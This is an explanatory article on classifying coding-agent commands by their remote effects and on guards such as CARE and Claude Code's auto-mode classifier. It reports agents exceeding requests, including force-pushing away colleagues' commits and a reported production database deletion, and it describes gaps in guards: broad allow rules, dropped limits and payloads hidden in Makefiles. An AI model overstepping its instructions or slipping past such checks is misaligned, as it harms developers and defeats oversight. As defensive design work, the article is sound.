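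People also make this mistake without an agent. In *Production database dropped by shadow-database-url mistake*, on Railway's forum, azarapersi describes running the same command against a production database and losing every table. In *Production PostgreSQL data wiped*, yousefnijim reports a similar accident in which 37 tables kept their structure but lost their data. A command that sounds like a read, and normally is one, is easy to run carelessly.

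### When a read gives something away

Even a remote read carries information to the other system. Consider a command that fetches a web page:

```
curl "https://example.com/check?token=ghp_..."
```

A request that only reads data can still leak a credential. If its address contains a GitHub token, the server receives the token and can record it, so whoever runs the server has it. Anthropic included credentials embedded in web addresses in a set of artificial data leaks it built to test its classifier, along with more obvious methods such as posting files and pushing code to untrusted servers.

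An agent can leak information this way without bad intent. When it searches the web for an error message, it may include a customer's name from the message. If it looks up an internal package on a public registry, the registry's operator learns that the package exists. Most of these disclosures are minor, but they could matter to a company preparing an unannounced product.

Commands that only read from a remote system can also expose its data. When an agent queries a customer table, the result becomes part of the conversation, which is often sent to a model on another company's servers. The database is unchanged and the developer may have been allowed to see the records, but a copy has left the company's systems. The owner of a leaked token can revoke it, but there is no general way to recover disclosed information.

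### How often agents cause this kind of damage

Nobody knows how often coding agents make harmful remote writes. Two studies from May 2026 measure neighboring things, and neither counts remote writes separately.

Tang and colleagues used a language model to search the logs of real sessions for episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or complained, and a second pass to discard claims that the log didn't support. This left 16,118 episodes. Most only took up the developer's time and reduced their trust, but 1,372 damaged code, files, settings or something outside the machine. The study's "external state" category, which covers remote pushes, deployments and calls to outside services, accounts for 3.57% of the damaging episodes, or about 49. The share was 7.82% in command-line sessions and 1.60% in code editors, perhaps because developers hand over broader tasks on the command line.

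External damage was rare in this sample but more likely to be hard to reverse. Five of about 49 external cases were rated hard to reverse, compared with one of about 1,040 in which the damage stayed within the code the agent was working on. The gap is large enough to take seriously, even though only 11 episodes in total received that rating and the model's severity ratings matched those of human experts only 64% of the time. When damage reached several places, the model recorded only the most serious location, so some mixed cases count as external.

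The 49 cases are better read as a minimum. The study counted damage only when developers complained about it in the conversation, so it would miss a problem that surfaced a week later. The category's boundaries are also loose, since the paper gives deploying the wrong page to a live website as an example of damage to the project, not to external state. The logs came from developers who shared them publicly, which leaves out most company work. Most importantly, the study doesn't report how many remote writes succeeded without complaint, so its figures can't be used to calculate a failure rate.

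Qu and colleagues tested agents on 500 invented scenarios in 24 categories. In each scenario, the request was harmless, but the agent had opportunities to exceed it. The table shows the four categories closest to remote writes, with the share of runs in each where the agent exceeded the request, from one repetition of the test.

| Category | Claude Code | OpenHands | Codex CLI | Gemini CLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
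| Git | 3.3% | 1.7% | 6.7% | 14.0% |
| Messages | 4.0% | 0.0% | 2.7% | 0.0% |
| Shared infrastructure | 0.0% | 2.0% | 1.3% | 10.4% |
| Sending data out | 3.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| All 24 categories | 12.4% | 2.3% | 8.5% | 12.9% |

Most of these rates are below the average for the same product, but that is weak evidence that agents take more care with remote systems. Each category has only 25 to 30 scenarios, and the three nonzero figures for Claude Code in the first four rows seem to rest on a single run each. The git category mixes remote operations with local ones, such as discarding uncommitted work. Qu and colleagues also acknowledge that an agent could write to a remote API without their network logger capturing it, so a zero may mean that the test missed what the agents did rather than that they behaved well.

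*SNARE* (2026), a follow-up benchmark, reports a higher rate, with overeager behavior in about one in five harmless tasks. But its scenarios were designed to provoke that behavior, and the rate covers local and remote actions together. The AI Incident Database includes the Supabase case and a report that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol deleted an engineer's production database during local testing, but public lists like this omit incidents that nobody reported.

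Service providers can best measure the rate, because their servers receive every remote write, including those that nobody complains about. But an agent normally uses its developer's credential, so providers can't distinguish the agent's deletions from the developer's in their records unless the agent identifies itself in some other way.

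## Classifying commands with rules

A command filter can improve on matching forbidden words by first determining how each command affects other systems, which is the difficult part. It can then apply one policy to commands that look different, such as `git push` and `npm publish`, based on how much harm a mistake would cause.

The simplest version of this idea is in spawn, a small tool that runs coding agents in a container. Its default mode, described in *Permissions*, sorts git and GitHub commands into local operations, remote reads and remote writes. The first two run freely, and remote writes wait for approval. The tool also holds `git remote add`, which changes only a local file. This is sensible because the file decides where later pushes go. But creating a harmless branch and deleting a colleague's branch are both pushes, so they get the same prompt. A developer who approves twenty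 harmless pushes a day may not look closely at the next one.

### Five effect classes

A finer scheme divides remote writes by how easily someone can undo them and whether they change who has access.

| Effect class | What it covers | Examples | Reasonable default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local only | Changes nothing outside the machine | `git commit`, `ls` | Apply the ordinary rules for local files |
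| Remote read | Fetches information from another system and is not meant to change it | `git ls-remote origin`, `gh pr view` | Run |
| Recoverable write | Changes another system in a way that the agent or its user can undo without help | Creating a branch, labelling an issue | Run, or ask on sensitive projects |
| Lasting write | Changes another system in a way that is hard to undo, or shows material to people who couldn't see it before | Dropping a database column, publishing a package | Ask |
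| Access change | Changes permissions, or creates, replaces or removes secrets | `gh secret set`, `aws iam attach-role-policy` | Ask every time, or deny |

The classes are in ascending order, so a guard can compare the classes of two commands and keep the higher one. The order reflects how closely a command's remote effects need checking, not how much damage the command can do. `rm -rf ~` deletes the user's home folder, which is worse than most remote writes, but it is classed as local only, so a guard still needs its usual checks on local files.

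Access changes rank highest because a wrong permission can make every later command more dangerous, even though a developer can often reverse the change in seconds. A remote read counts as a lasting write if the request itself sends private data to someone who shouldn't have it.

Soft deletes are a borderline case. A deletion that the user can reverse for 48 hours is recoverable if somebody will notice it in that time. If an agent is working unattended over a long weekend, it's safer to treat the deletion as permanent.

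### The procedure

The following pseudocode assigns a class to a command and then decides what to do with it. `policy` is the team's choice of run, ask or deny for each class.

```
classify(command):
    highest = LOCAL_ONLY
    unknown = []

    for part in split(command):
        program, subcommand, options = parse(part)
        target, credential = resolve(part)
        class = lookup(program, subcommand, options,
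                       target, credential)
        if class is missing:
            add part to unknown
        else:
            highest = max(highest, class)

    return highest, unknown

decide(command):
    highest, unknown = classify(command)
    if policy[highest] is DENY:  return DENY
    if unknown is not empty:     return ASK
    return policy[highest]
```

For example, `split` divides the command `git add . && git commit -m "Fix login" && git push origin feature` into three parts. The first two are local only and the push is a recoverable write, so the whole command is classified as a recoverable write. If the team's policy lets recoverable writes run, the developer sees no prompt.

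The procedure keeps unknown parts of a command separate from the five classes. If "unknown" ranked below the known classes, a guard would run any unfamiliar program that appeared in the same command as a harmless one. If it ranked above them, an unfamiliar program could make the guard ask about a command it should deny. The pseudocode checks for a denial first, so the guard denies a forbidden access change whatever else the command contains.

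**Splitting** requires a proper shell parser, because a shell can join commands with operators such as `&&`, `;` and `|` and can nest one command inside another. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Sema Code*, describe a framework for building coding agents into other software that applies a two-way version of this procedure. For a compound command made of the parts c₁ to cₚ, it uses this test:

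```
allow the command  if and only if  head(cᵢ) is in W for every i
```

Here `head` is the beginning of a part and `W` is the list of allowed beginnings. If any part is unlisted, a language model checks the whole command for signs of injected instructions, and then the command goes to the developer. OpenHands, one of the open-source agents in the study by Barbaste and colleagues, applies the same principle to risk analyzers. It can run several on an action and keep the worst verdict, and it treats the action as high risk if an analyzer fails.

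Finding a command's target and credential may require reading the git configuration, environment variables or a settings file. These sources don't show whether the server is in production or what the credential permits, so the team has to supply that information in advance. Without it, the rules assign a command the same class whether it targets a test database or a production one.

A command can also change its own target. In `cd ../billing && terraform apply`, the second part runs in another project's folder, with that project's settings. A guard that resolves every part from the starting folder will look up the wrong cloud account. The guard should either track folder changes or treat the target as unknown.

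A guard that gives a command the highest class of any of its parts misses harm that comes from combining the parts. Printing a file of passwords is local only, and a web search is a remote read, but a command that puts the passwords into the search discloses them. The guard can reduce this problem by raising the class whenever a part that reads a sensitive file passes its output to a part that uses the network.

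The procedure is short because most of the work happens inside `lookup`. Nobody can list every command by hand, so a guard's author will want to reuse existing labels. Four kinds are available, but none was designed to answer this question.

### HTTP methods

The HTTP standard assigns two useful properties to web request methods. A method is safe if the client isn't asking the server to change anything (MDN, *Safe (HTTP Methods)*), and idempotent if several identical requests are meant to have the same effect as one (MDN, *Idempotent*). IANA's official list of methods, the *Hypertext Transfer Protocol (HTTP) Method Registry* (2014), records both properties and refers to RFC 9110, the current HTTP standard, for the common methods.

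| Method | Safe | Idempotent | Effect class |
|---|---|---|---|
| GET, HEAD, OPTIONS | Yes | Yes | Remote read |
| QUERY | Yes | Yes | Remote read |
| PUT, DELETE | No | Yes | Some kind of write |
| POST, PATCH | No | Not guaranteed | Unknown for POST; some kind of write for PATCH |

Only safety helps to separate reads from writes. Idempotence means that a client can repeat a request whose answer got lost, but an idempotent request can still be harmful. For example, deleting a database is idempotent because doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once, but the data is still lost.

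*The HTTP QUERY Method* (Reschke, Snell and Bishop, 2026) defines QUERY as a safe and idempotent method that carries a body, meaning a block of data sent with the request. Before QUERY existed, a long search had to go into the web address of a GET request or the body of a POST. InfoQ (2026) explains that programs between the client and the server have to treat a POST as a request that changes something. Guards have the same problem. If services adopt QUERY, a guard will be able to recognize many complicated searches as reads, but the standard dates only from June 2026, and existing services will go on using POST for years. A guard written before then won't recognize the method and should prompt the user about it, which is annoying but harmless.

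An HTTP method doesn't show whether a write can be undone. DELETE may remove a draft comment or a customer's account. Methods also help only if the service follows the convention, and most commands don't show one. For example, `gh pr merge` sends web requests that the developer never sees. Even with `curl`, the guard has to account for the program's defaults, because adding data with `-d` changes the method from GET to POST without the word POST appearing in the command.

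### GraphQL operation types

Since GraphQL services usually accept reads and writes alike as POST requests, a guard has to look inside the payload, a GraphQL document that labels each operation as a `query`, which reads, or a `mutation`, which writes. (There is also a `subscription`, which asks for a stream of updates and normally counts as a read.)

A guard needs a GraphQL parser to use these labels reliably. Searching for the word "mutation" would wrongly flag a query for articles about genetic mutations. One document can also define several operations, and a separate field in the request selects which one to run. If a mutation calls several functions, the guard should classify each and keep the highest class, as it does for shell commands.

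The `mutation` label only distinguishes writes from reads. Renaming a project and deleting a volume are both mutations, and each service chooses its own names for them, so someone has to assign each service's mutations to effect classes one by one. `volumeDelete` is easy to classify by name, but `projectUpdate` could cover anything from correcting a typo to making a private project public, depending on the fields in the request.

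Some GraphQL services let clients send an identifier for a stored operation instead of its text. A local guard can't classify such a request unless it can obtain the list of stored operations, because it has no text to parse. Operation types, like HTTP methods, are a convention, so a service's developer can write a query that changes data.

### Cloud access levels

Amazon Web Services (AWS) divides the operations in its permission system into five access levels, which come closest to the five effect classes.

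| AWS access level | Example | Nearest effect class |
|---|---|---|
| List | `s3:ListBucket` lists the files in a storage area | Remote read |
| Read | `s3:GetObject` fetches a file | Remote read |
| Write | `ec2:TerminateInstances` destroys a virtual machine | Recoverable or lasting write |
| Permissions management | `iam:AttachRolePolicy` gives a role new powers | Access change |
| Tagging | `ec2:CreateTags` adds labels to a resource | Usually a recoverable write |

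Permissions management is the most useful level for a guard, because neither HTTP nor GraphQL distinguishes access changes from other writes. Write is the least useful, because it covers both starting a virtual machine and terminating one. An option can also matter more than the operation. For example, a caller deleting an AWS database can choose whether to leave a final backup.

Some operations at the other levels are also hard to classify. `secretsmanager:GetSecretValue` is a Read operation that returns a password. It doesn't fit the definition of an access change, but it puts the password into the agent's conversation, so it is safer for the guard to ask first. Tagging can affect access too, because some companies write permission rules that depend on tags. Relabelling a server there from `staging` to `production` can change who may use it.

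A guard also has to translate commands into operations. For example, `aws s3 sync` lists files, reads them and writes copies, and with `--delete` it also removes files from the destination. The command's class is the highest class among the operations it performs, so it can depend on the options.

### Tool annotations in the Model Context Protocol

Agents can also act on remote systems without the shell, for example through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to outside tools. A program called an MCP server offers tools, such as `search_emails` or `delete_file`, and the harness makes them available to the model. The server can attach four labels to each tool. The official MCP blog (2026) explains what the labels mean and what a harness should assume when one is missing.

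| Label | Question it answers | Assumed answer if missing |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | Does the tool leave its environment unchanged? | No |
| `destructiveHint` | If it makes changes, can they destroy something and not just add to it? | Yes |
| `idempotentHint` | Is it safe to repeat the call with the same arguments? | No |
| `openWorldHint` | Does the tool deal with an open-ended set of outside systems or people? | Yes |

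The assumptions are rightly cautious. A tool with no labels counts as one that may destroy something on an outside system, so a harness that follows the standard will ask before using it. But according to the same post, many servers provide no labels, and harnesses vary in how strictly they apply the assumptions.

These labels don't exactly match effect classes. A server could truthfully mark a tool that publishes packages as non-destructive because publishing only adds something, even though nobody can retrieve the downloaded copies. Moving a file to the trash is destructive but easy to reverse. For this reason, a separate post about the Model Context Protocol (2026) discusses a proposed `reversibleHint`. It also discusses an `egressHint` for tools that can send data outside. `openWorldHint` doesn't separate local from remote either. A company's internal database may be a closed system under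 the standard and still be on a server in another country.

The larger problem is that the server labels its own tools, so a badly written or dishonest server can label a tool read-only and have it delete files. When contributors first discussed the labels, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, thought trustworthy information would be very useful but wondered what a client could do with a flag it couldn't trust. To address this, the standard calls every label a hint and requires clients to distrust hints unless they trust the server. The documentation of MCP's Java library, Model Context Protocol's *Record Class McpSchema.ToolAnnotations*, is stricter and tells clients never to base decisions about using a tool on hints from untrusted servers.

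An untrusted hint seems safe to use only for raising a tool's class. If an unfamiliar server labels a tool destructive, a guard loses little by treating it as destructive. The guard should lower a class only when the hint comes from a server that the guard's users control or have good reason to trust. But according to the Model Context Protocol blog, most clients treat installing a server as sufficient evidence of trust, so this distinction is still mostly a proposal.

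The four labels date from March 2025. A new revision of the protocol came out on 28 July 2026, and the charter of the Model Context Protocol group that examines annotations lists the same four as the existing set. The group is considering whether labels could change while a program runs. That would help with a tool such as `run_sql`, which may read data in one call and delete data in the next.

A guard can't tell from the HTTP method alone whether a request changes a remote system. Composio's *The MCP 2026-07-28 Update* shows a search for "otters" sent as a POST request under the new revision. A header gives the tool's name, `search`, so a guard that can inspect the request can at least look up that tool.

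### Ten commands classified

The next table applies the procedure to ten commands. It assumes an ordinary team repository in which a push to `feature` doesn't start a deployment.

| Command or request | Effect class | Deciding fact |
|---|---|---|
| `git fetch` | Remote read | It downloads commits and changes only local records |
| `git push origin feature` | Recoverable write | It adds commits to a branch that the user can move back |
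| `git push --force origin main` | Lasting write | It can discard other people's commits from the shared branch |
| `gh pr merge 42` | Lasting write | It changes the shared branch and may start a deployment |
| GraphQL `query { volume(id: "7f3a") { name } }` | Remote read | The operation is a query |
| GraphQL `mutation { volumeDelete(volumeId: "7f3a") }` | Lasting write | The service's list of mutations shows that it deletes a disk |
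| `terraform apply` | Lasting write at least | It may replace resources that hold data |
| `npm publish` | Lasting write | Other people can download the package |
| `gh secret set API_KEY` | Access change | It replaces a value that GitHub won't show again |
| `make deploy` | Unknown | The operation is in another file |

Some of these classifications are debatable. A developer can reverse a merge with a new commit, so it's reasonable to call `gh pr merge` recoverable on a project where merging triggers nothing else. The table puts it in the higher class because many teams deploy from their main branch, and reversing the merge doesn't undo what the deployment has already done.

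`terraform apply` could belong in any of the write classes, because it may add a label to a server, delete a database or give a stranger access to both. Terraform makes a plan before it changes anything, so a guard that can read the plan can classify each change separately. If the guard can see only the command, it should ask for approval.

`volumeDelete` shows how a lookup table can become out of date. Railway added a grace period to API deletions after the PocketOS incident, so a team could now lower the mutation's classification to recoverable. The request itself hasn't changed, and only someone following Railway's announcements would know to update the entry. Changes in the other direction are more worrying, because a guard would keep allowing a command that had become dangerous.

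`make deploy` can't get a class from its text at all. `make` is a program that looks up a name in a file called a Makefile and runs the commands listed there. One project's Makefile might contain this:

```
deploy:
	cp -r build/ public/
```

That copies some files into another folder on the same machine and is local only. Another project might have this:

```
deploy:
	terraform apply -auto-approve
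```

The command `make deploy` can do different things in two projects. In one, it might run a Terraform command that changes the company's cloud resources without asking anyone to confirm. The word "deploy" suggests a remote write, but it is only a name somebody chose, and a target called `test` could contain the same Terraform command.

A guard can often improve on this by reading the Makefile and applying the procedure to each command it finds. If those commands call further scripts, as `npm run clean` can, the guard should at some point stop and ask the developer for approval. If the developer approves, the guard should record both the command and the contents of the files it read. Otherwise the agent can later edit the Makefile for a legitimate reason, and the old approval will cover commands the developer never saw.

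spawn allows all build tools, including `make`, so `make deploy` starts without a prompt. It partly makes up for this by putting small checking scripts in front of git and GitHub's program. If the Makefile runs `git push`, the check happens when git starts, and the developer gets a prompt after all. A check at that point doesn't need to predict what the Makefile will do. But it covers only the two programs that have checking scripts, so the Terraform version above would go through.

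### How OpenCode scopes approvals

Most harnesses let developers approve a command permanently so that they aren't asked about it repeatedly. The harness must then determine which future commands count as the same one. OpenCode uses the word-count dictionary described earlier. The number for `npm run` is three, so approving `npm run clean` covers any command that starts with those three words, but not `npm run deploy`.

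This is much better than approving all of `npm`. Barbaste and colleagues call it the distinctive investment of OpenCode's permission system. The parser handles both bash and PowerShell, and the prompt shows the developer the exact text. For commands that handle files, OpenCode also works out which paths they will touch and asks again if any path is outside the project.

The dictionary, which a language model wrote, measures how specific a command's name is but contains nothing about the command's effects. A permanent approval of a feature-branch push therefore appears to cover a force push to `main` as well. Including an effect class in the approval would avoid this. For example, "Always allow `git push` when it is a recoverable write" would still save the developer most of the prompts but would require a new decision for the force push.

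OpenCode applies the last rule that matches, so a developer who thinks of it could add a later rule that holds force pushes. OpenCode has no built-in list of dangerous commands, though such a list might not help much with remote systems. Hermes, an open-source agent from Nous Research, blocks commands that match any of twelve patterns, even when the user has switched off approvals. The examples that Barbaste and colleagues name, such as erasing the disk or shutting down the computer, all harm the local machine.

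OpenAI's Codex lets the author of a rule list example commands that should and shouldn't match it, and checks them when it loads the file. A rule that allows `git status` can list `git push` as a command that must not match. This catches mistakes, such as a rule that is too broad, but only for commands the author thought to include.

Even carefully written text patterns have limits. Anthropic's documentation says that text rules for pushes don't match every form of a push. It also warns that a narrow allow rule can let through a destructive argument that the rule's author didn't anticipate.

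### CARE: scores first, a model for the doubtful cases

Rules are fast and give the same answer each time, but a language model can handle commands that nobody listed. *CARE* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combines the two in a guard for shell commands. Rules check every command, and a model classifies only those the rules leave undecided. The guard receives the command and a little information about the local file system. It doesn't receive the user's request, so it can't check whether anyone asked for the action.

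CARE first rewrites the command in a standard form, so that differences in quoting and wrapping matter less. It then gives the command four scores between 0 and 1:

- a semantic score for the kind of program, from a list of about 250 program names;
- a path score for the files involved, which is high for stored credentials and for writes to system folders;
- a pattern score from 139 rules for known dangerous commands, most of them drawn from public catalogues of attack techniques;
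- a structure score for risky constructions, such as sending downloaded text straight to a shell.

The total is a weighted sum:

```
score = 0.3 × semantic + 0.3 × path + 0.3 × pattern + 0.1 × structure
```

CARE allows a command with a total score below 0.15 and denies one with a total of 0.35 or more. Between those values, it denies the command if any single score provides strong evidence, such as access to a stored credential. Otherwise, it sends the command, the total and the list of matched rules to the language model Qwen3-Coder-30B, which has instructions to refuse when in doubt.

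The paper gives the example of `rsync -avz ./build/ admin@gpu01:/data/`, which copies a folder to another machine. `rsync` gets a semantic score of 0.40, and a rule about transfers between machines gives 0.75. The weighted total is 0.3 × 0.40 + 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.345, just below the threshold for denial. No single score is decisive, so the command goes to the model, which allows it.

Liu and colleagues ran their main test on 220 dangerous commands and 329 harmless ones. The table compares CARE with some of the other guards they tested. The false-negative rate is the share of dangerous commands that a guard let through, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless ones that it blocked.

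| Guard | False-negative rate | False-positive rate | Average time per command |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 text patterns | 82.7% | 0.0% | 0.01 ms |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B judging every command | 32.7% | 11.3% | 45.9 ms |
| Granite Guardian, IBM's safety model | 17.7% | 45.9% | 17.3 ms |
| CARE, rules only | 24.1% | 1.8% | 0.34 ms |
| CARE with the model | 24.1% | 0.9% | 2.32 ms |

CARE has the best balance of the five, almost entirely because of the rules. The model classified only 23 of the 549 commands and changed the result for three, all harmless uses of `rsync`. That difference is not statistically significant. The list of program types mattered most. Without it, the rules missed 57.7% of the dangerous commands.

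Liu and colleagues calculate that if 100 of every 10,000 agent commands were dangerous, CARE would stop about 76 of them and still miss about 24. It would also block about 90 of the 9,900 harmless commands, or 0.9%. That rate may be optimistic, because CARE with the model blocked between 8% and 13% of commands on three further sets of harmless commands.

Adding the model weakened the guard in another test. Liu and colleagues had Qwen3-Coder-30B generate 600 commands from harmful requests, then ran the commands that each guard allowed, using an isolated container. With no guard, 74.8% ran successfully. CARE's rules reduced this to 37.3%, but adding the model raised it to 52.5% because the model allowed commands that the rules had flagged. The same model generated and judged the commands, which may explain some of the increase. A team that mainly wants to prevent damage would do better with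 the rules alone.

CARE treats remote systems more crudely than files. It puts `curl`, `wget`, `rsync` and `scp` in one type, network fetch, although `scp` can also send files. This type has a semantic score of 0.40. If nothing else about a `curl` command raises its score, the total is 0.12 and the command runs. A program missing from the list gets a semantic score of 0.35, for a total of 0.105, so CARE also lets it run without asking.

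Asking for approval would interrupt developers over harmless commands. Lowering the first threshold from 0.15 to 0.10 would put both unlisted programs and plain network commands in the doubtful range. With the rules alone, which block everything doubtful, the lower threshold reduced the false-negative rate from 24.1% to 3.2% but raised the false-positive rate from 1.8% to 23.1%. The paper doesn't say which commands account for the change, but these two kinds are probably a large part of it. A developer who had to approve nearly a quarter of all harmless commands would probably switch the guard off. A longer list of programs, with separate entries for remote reads and writes, might avoid some of those prompts.

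None of these figures measures how well CARE prevents harmful remote writes. Its rules cover seven kinds of danger, including file destruction, credential theft and misuse of computing power, but not deletions through a remote service's API. The container test couldn't have detected such deletions either, because Liu and colleagues had cut the container off from outside networks. A command to delete a database on another server would have failed, and the test would have counted it as harmless.

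## Classifying commands with a model that reads the user's request

An effect class describes what a command does but not whether the user asked for it. Suppose a developer combines ten commits on a feature branch into one. Git rejects an ordinary push of the rewritten branch, so the developer tells the agent to force-push it, and the agent runs `git push --force origin feature`. In another session, a developer asks the agent only to fix a failing test. The agent's push fails because a colleague has added commits to the branch, so the agent runs the same force push, which discards the colleague's commits. CARE and other guards that evaluate only the command have to treat both cases alike, so they either interrupt a developer who gave an explicit order or let the agent discard a colleague's work.

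A language model can compare the command with the request. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models do this when the evidence of permission is explicit. Each of its 40 scenarios placed one operation, such as a money transfer or a deployment, in four contexts. The evidence permitted the operation in two of them and didn't in the other two, for example because somebody had withdrawn the permission. A guard that always allowed or always blocked would get half the cases wrong. Two of the eight guards, Qwen3.5-27B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS Safeguard, judged all 160 cases correctly. Qwen3Guard, which screens for harmful content and has no rules about permission, let through 72 of the 80 forbidden operations. So a capable model can follow authorization that is written down clearly, but developers' requests to coding agents are seldom that clear.

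### What auto mode's classifier receives

In Claude Code's auto mode, a model that reads the user's request classifies the agent's commands before they run. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) announced the mode as a research preview on 24 March, and it became generally available on 10 July.

Many actions skip the classifier. Tools that can't change anything, such as those for reading files and searching text, run at once. So do edits to files inside the project, because the developer can review them in version control. Commands that match a narrow allow rule, such as one for `npm test`, also skip the classifier. Auto mode suspends broad rules, such as one that allows every `python` command, because an agent could use them to do almost anything. Developers can also suspend the narrow shell rules with the `classifyAllShell` setting, which Anthropic says makes those commands wait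 for a verdict. Most other actions go to the classifier, including web requests, calls to outside tools and the remaining shell commands.

The classifier, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 at launch, receives the user's messages, the agent's tool calls and `CLAUDE.md`, a file of standing instructions for the project that the agent also reads. The harness removes everything else the agent wrote and all tool output. Suppose a developer asks the agent to remove old branches. The agent runs a command to list the branches with their authors, remarks that three look abandoned and issues a command to delete those three. The classifier receives the request and the two commands, but not the list or the remark.

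Anthropic gives two reasons for withholding the agent's prose and tool output from the classifier. An agent's claim, such as "this target is definitely agent-owned", might lead the classifier to make a bad decision, and tool output may contain instructions that an attacker planted in a web page or file. In Anthropic's tests, including the prose and tool output made the classifier worse at judging overeager actions. Withholding the user's messages as well, so that only tool calls remained, produced the fewest misses, but the classifier then blocked actions the user had plainly asked for. This is good evidence that a guard of this kind needs to read the user's request.

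The classifier doesn't see command output. If the agent tries to cancel job `abc123` and the user never mentioned that job, the classifier can't determine whether the agent found the identifier on the server or made it up. It also can't read the result of a command that checks whether a repository is public. Anthropic has since filled some of these gaps. In August 2026, it reported that auto mode now checks whether a push or pull request is going to a public, private or trusted repository. The classifier also receives the repository's current status before a command such as `git reset --hard`, which discards uncommitted work.

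An agent can delegate part of its task to a second agent, called a subagent. The first agent's instructions then take the place of the user's request, so anything the first agent ordered would look authorized. Auto mode therefore checks the task when the agent hands it over, while the user's request is still available for comparison. When the subagent finishes, the classifier reviews its actions and adds a warning to the results if it finds a problem.

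### Trusted places, block rules and exceptions

The classifier's prompt combines fixed instructions with lists that a team can edit. The fixed instructions tell the model to judge an action by its real effect, whatever the command looks like. If the agent writes a deletion request to a file and then sends the file with `curl`, the classifier can find the request in the earlier tool call. This catches some hidden payloads that a command filter misses. It works less well for a Makefile already in the project, because the file's contents would enter the session only as tool output.

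One list, called the environment, contains the places the team trusts. By default, these are the working directory and the repository's configured remotes. The team adds its own storage, domains and services in ordinary English, as it would describe them to a new engineer. Until the team lists its production systems, the classifier relies on clues such as `prod` in a host's name, which a live database called `db-main` would lack.

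Further lists contain block rules and exceptions. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode for Claude Code*, quotes several of the launch-day defaults. One block rule covers force pushes, the deletion of remote branches and other changes to remote history. Another covers mass deletion in cloud storage. Under the exceptions, requests that only read data may run unless the session shows the agent using them to scout for a blocked action. The agent may also install packages that the project already lists, provided it hasn't edited the list during the session.

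The classifier applies the rules in this order:

1. A hard-deny rule blocks the action even if the user asked for it. The built-in one covers sending private data outside.
2. A soft-deny rule blocks the action unless an exception or a specific request clears it.
3. An allow entry clears a soft denial.
4. A message that directly and specifically describes the action also clears a soft denial.

A request to "force-push this branch" therefore exempts the command from the rule against force pushes, but a request to "clean up the repo" doesn't. Auto mode can allow one of the two force pushes and block the other even though the command is the same.

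The lists are easy to weaken by accident. If a team writes its own soft-deny list without the entry `"$defaults"`, that list replaces all the built-in soft rules, including those on force pushes and production deployments. A developer's personal allow entry can also override a soft rule set by the company, so a company that needs a firm limit should use a hard-deny rule or an ordinary deny rule. A downloaded project can't loosen the rules, because the classifier ignores auto mode rules in a project's own settings files. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*, those files can't switch a session into auto mode either.

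A developer can also set a limit in conversation, such as "don't push until I review". The classifier enforces the limit while it can read the message. In a long session, however, the harness shortens the earlier conversation to save space and may drop the limit. Anthropic's *Configure auto mode* recommends an ask or deny rule for a limit that has to last.

### The two stages and what happens after a denial

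In a fast first check, the model reads the session and answers yes or no to blocking the action, without reasoning. It is instructed to err on the side of blocking. If it answers no, the action runs. If it answers yes, it gets the same input again with a different final instruction, which asks it to reason carefully, and its second answer is final. Because the rest of the input is the same, the system can reuse most of the computation from the first check.

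The agent receives the reason for a denial and an instruction to look for a safer path without working around the block. After repeated denials, Claude Code normally prompts the developer, but in an unattended run it ends the process. A developer who disagrees with a denial can open a list of recent denials and let the agent try again.

Claude Code also blocks an action when the classifier returns no usable answer. That is the safe choice, but it can make a guard look better in testing than it is. In one of Jing and colleagues' runs, a small model had to return its decision in an elaborate format. The guard stopped all 80 forbidden operations, but in 58 of those cases its answer was unreadable. It also allowed only 10 of the 80 permitted operations. When Jing and colleagues forced the model to keep to the format, it allowed 71 of the permitted operations and still stopped every forbidden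 one.

### Anthropic's error rates

Anthropic published results for three sets of actions when it described auto mode's design:

| Test set | Actions | Measure | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real tool calls by Anthropic's employees | 10,000 | False-positive rate | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real overeager actions | 52 | False-negative rate | 6.6% | 17% |
| Synthetic attempts to send data out | 1,000 | False-negative rate | 1.8% | 5.7% |

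The 52 overeager actions matter most for an agent that is trying to help. They came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards. The set is small because an action could be included only if the agent attempted something dangerous during real work and someone noticed.

A rate of 17% means about 9 misses in 52, which leaves a lot of room for chance. The Wilson interval, a standard range for a proportion from a small sample, shows how much:

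```
n = 52    p = 9/52 = 0.173    z = 1.96 for 95% confidence

center     = (p + z²/2n) / (1 + z²/n)                  = 0.196
half-width = z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²) / (1 + z²/n)   = 0.102

interval   = 0.094 to 0.297
```

The true miss rate could therefore plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Even that range assumes that the 52 cases are typical. They leave out dangerous actions that nobody noticed, and the classifier may do better or worse on those. (The filter's 6.6% isn't a whole number of actions out of 52, so Anthropic may have averaged several runs.)

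If 10 of 10,000 actions were dangerous, auto mode with both stages would miss about 1.7 of them and wrongly block about 40 of the 9,990 harmless actions. The fast filter alone would miss about 0.7 and wrongly block about 850. The reasoning stage would therefore remove about 800 false alarms but let through one more dangerous action. About five in six of the remaining blocks would still be mistaken, which is tolerable because the agent usually only has to retry after a mistaken block.

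Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on what the extra dangerous action does. It is worthwhile if the action deletes a scratch branch, but a team might reasonably accept the 800 retries to avoid losing a production database. Anthropic's figures don't separate remote writes from local actions, so they don't show how well the classifier protects a server.

### Vague approval

Anthropic examined the misses and found that in most of them the classifier had identified the dangerous action, such as a force push or a deletion, but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. For instance, one user had asked the agent to "clean up the PR", which doesn't mention force-pushing. In other cases, the user had approved a similar action earlier, and the classifier wrongly applied that approval to a new one. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's prompt but found no change whose benefits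 outweighed its drawbacks.

Judging whether a user authorized a command is hard because people usually ask for a goal without listing the steps. Users who ask an agent to fix a bug don't mention running the tests or creating a branch, and a guard that required explicit consent for every step would make the agent useless. Auto mode's soft-deny rules require explicit consent only for dangerous actions, which seems right, but the model still has to decide how specific the user's request must be. For example, "Delete the old preview databases" asks for deletion but doesn't specify which databases count as old. A classifier that checks only for permission to delete will accept whichever databases the agent chose.

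### The change in the rules on pushes

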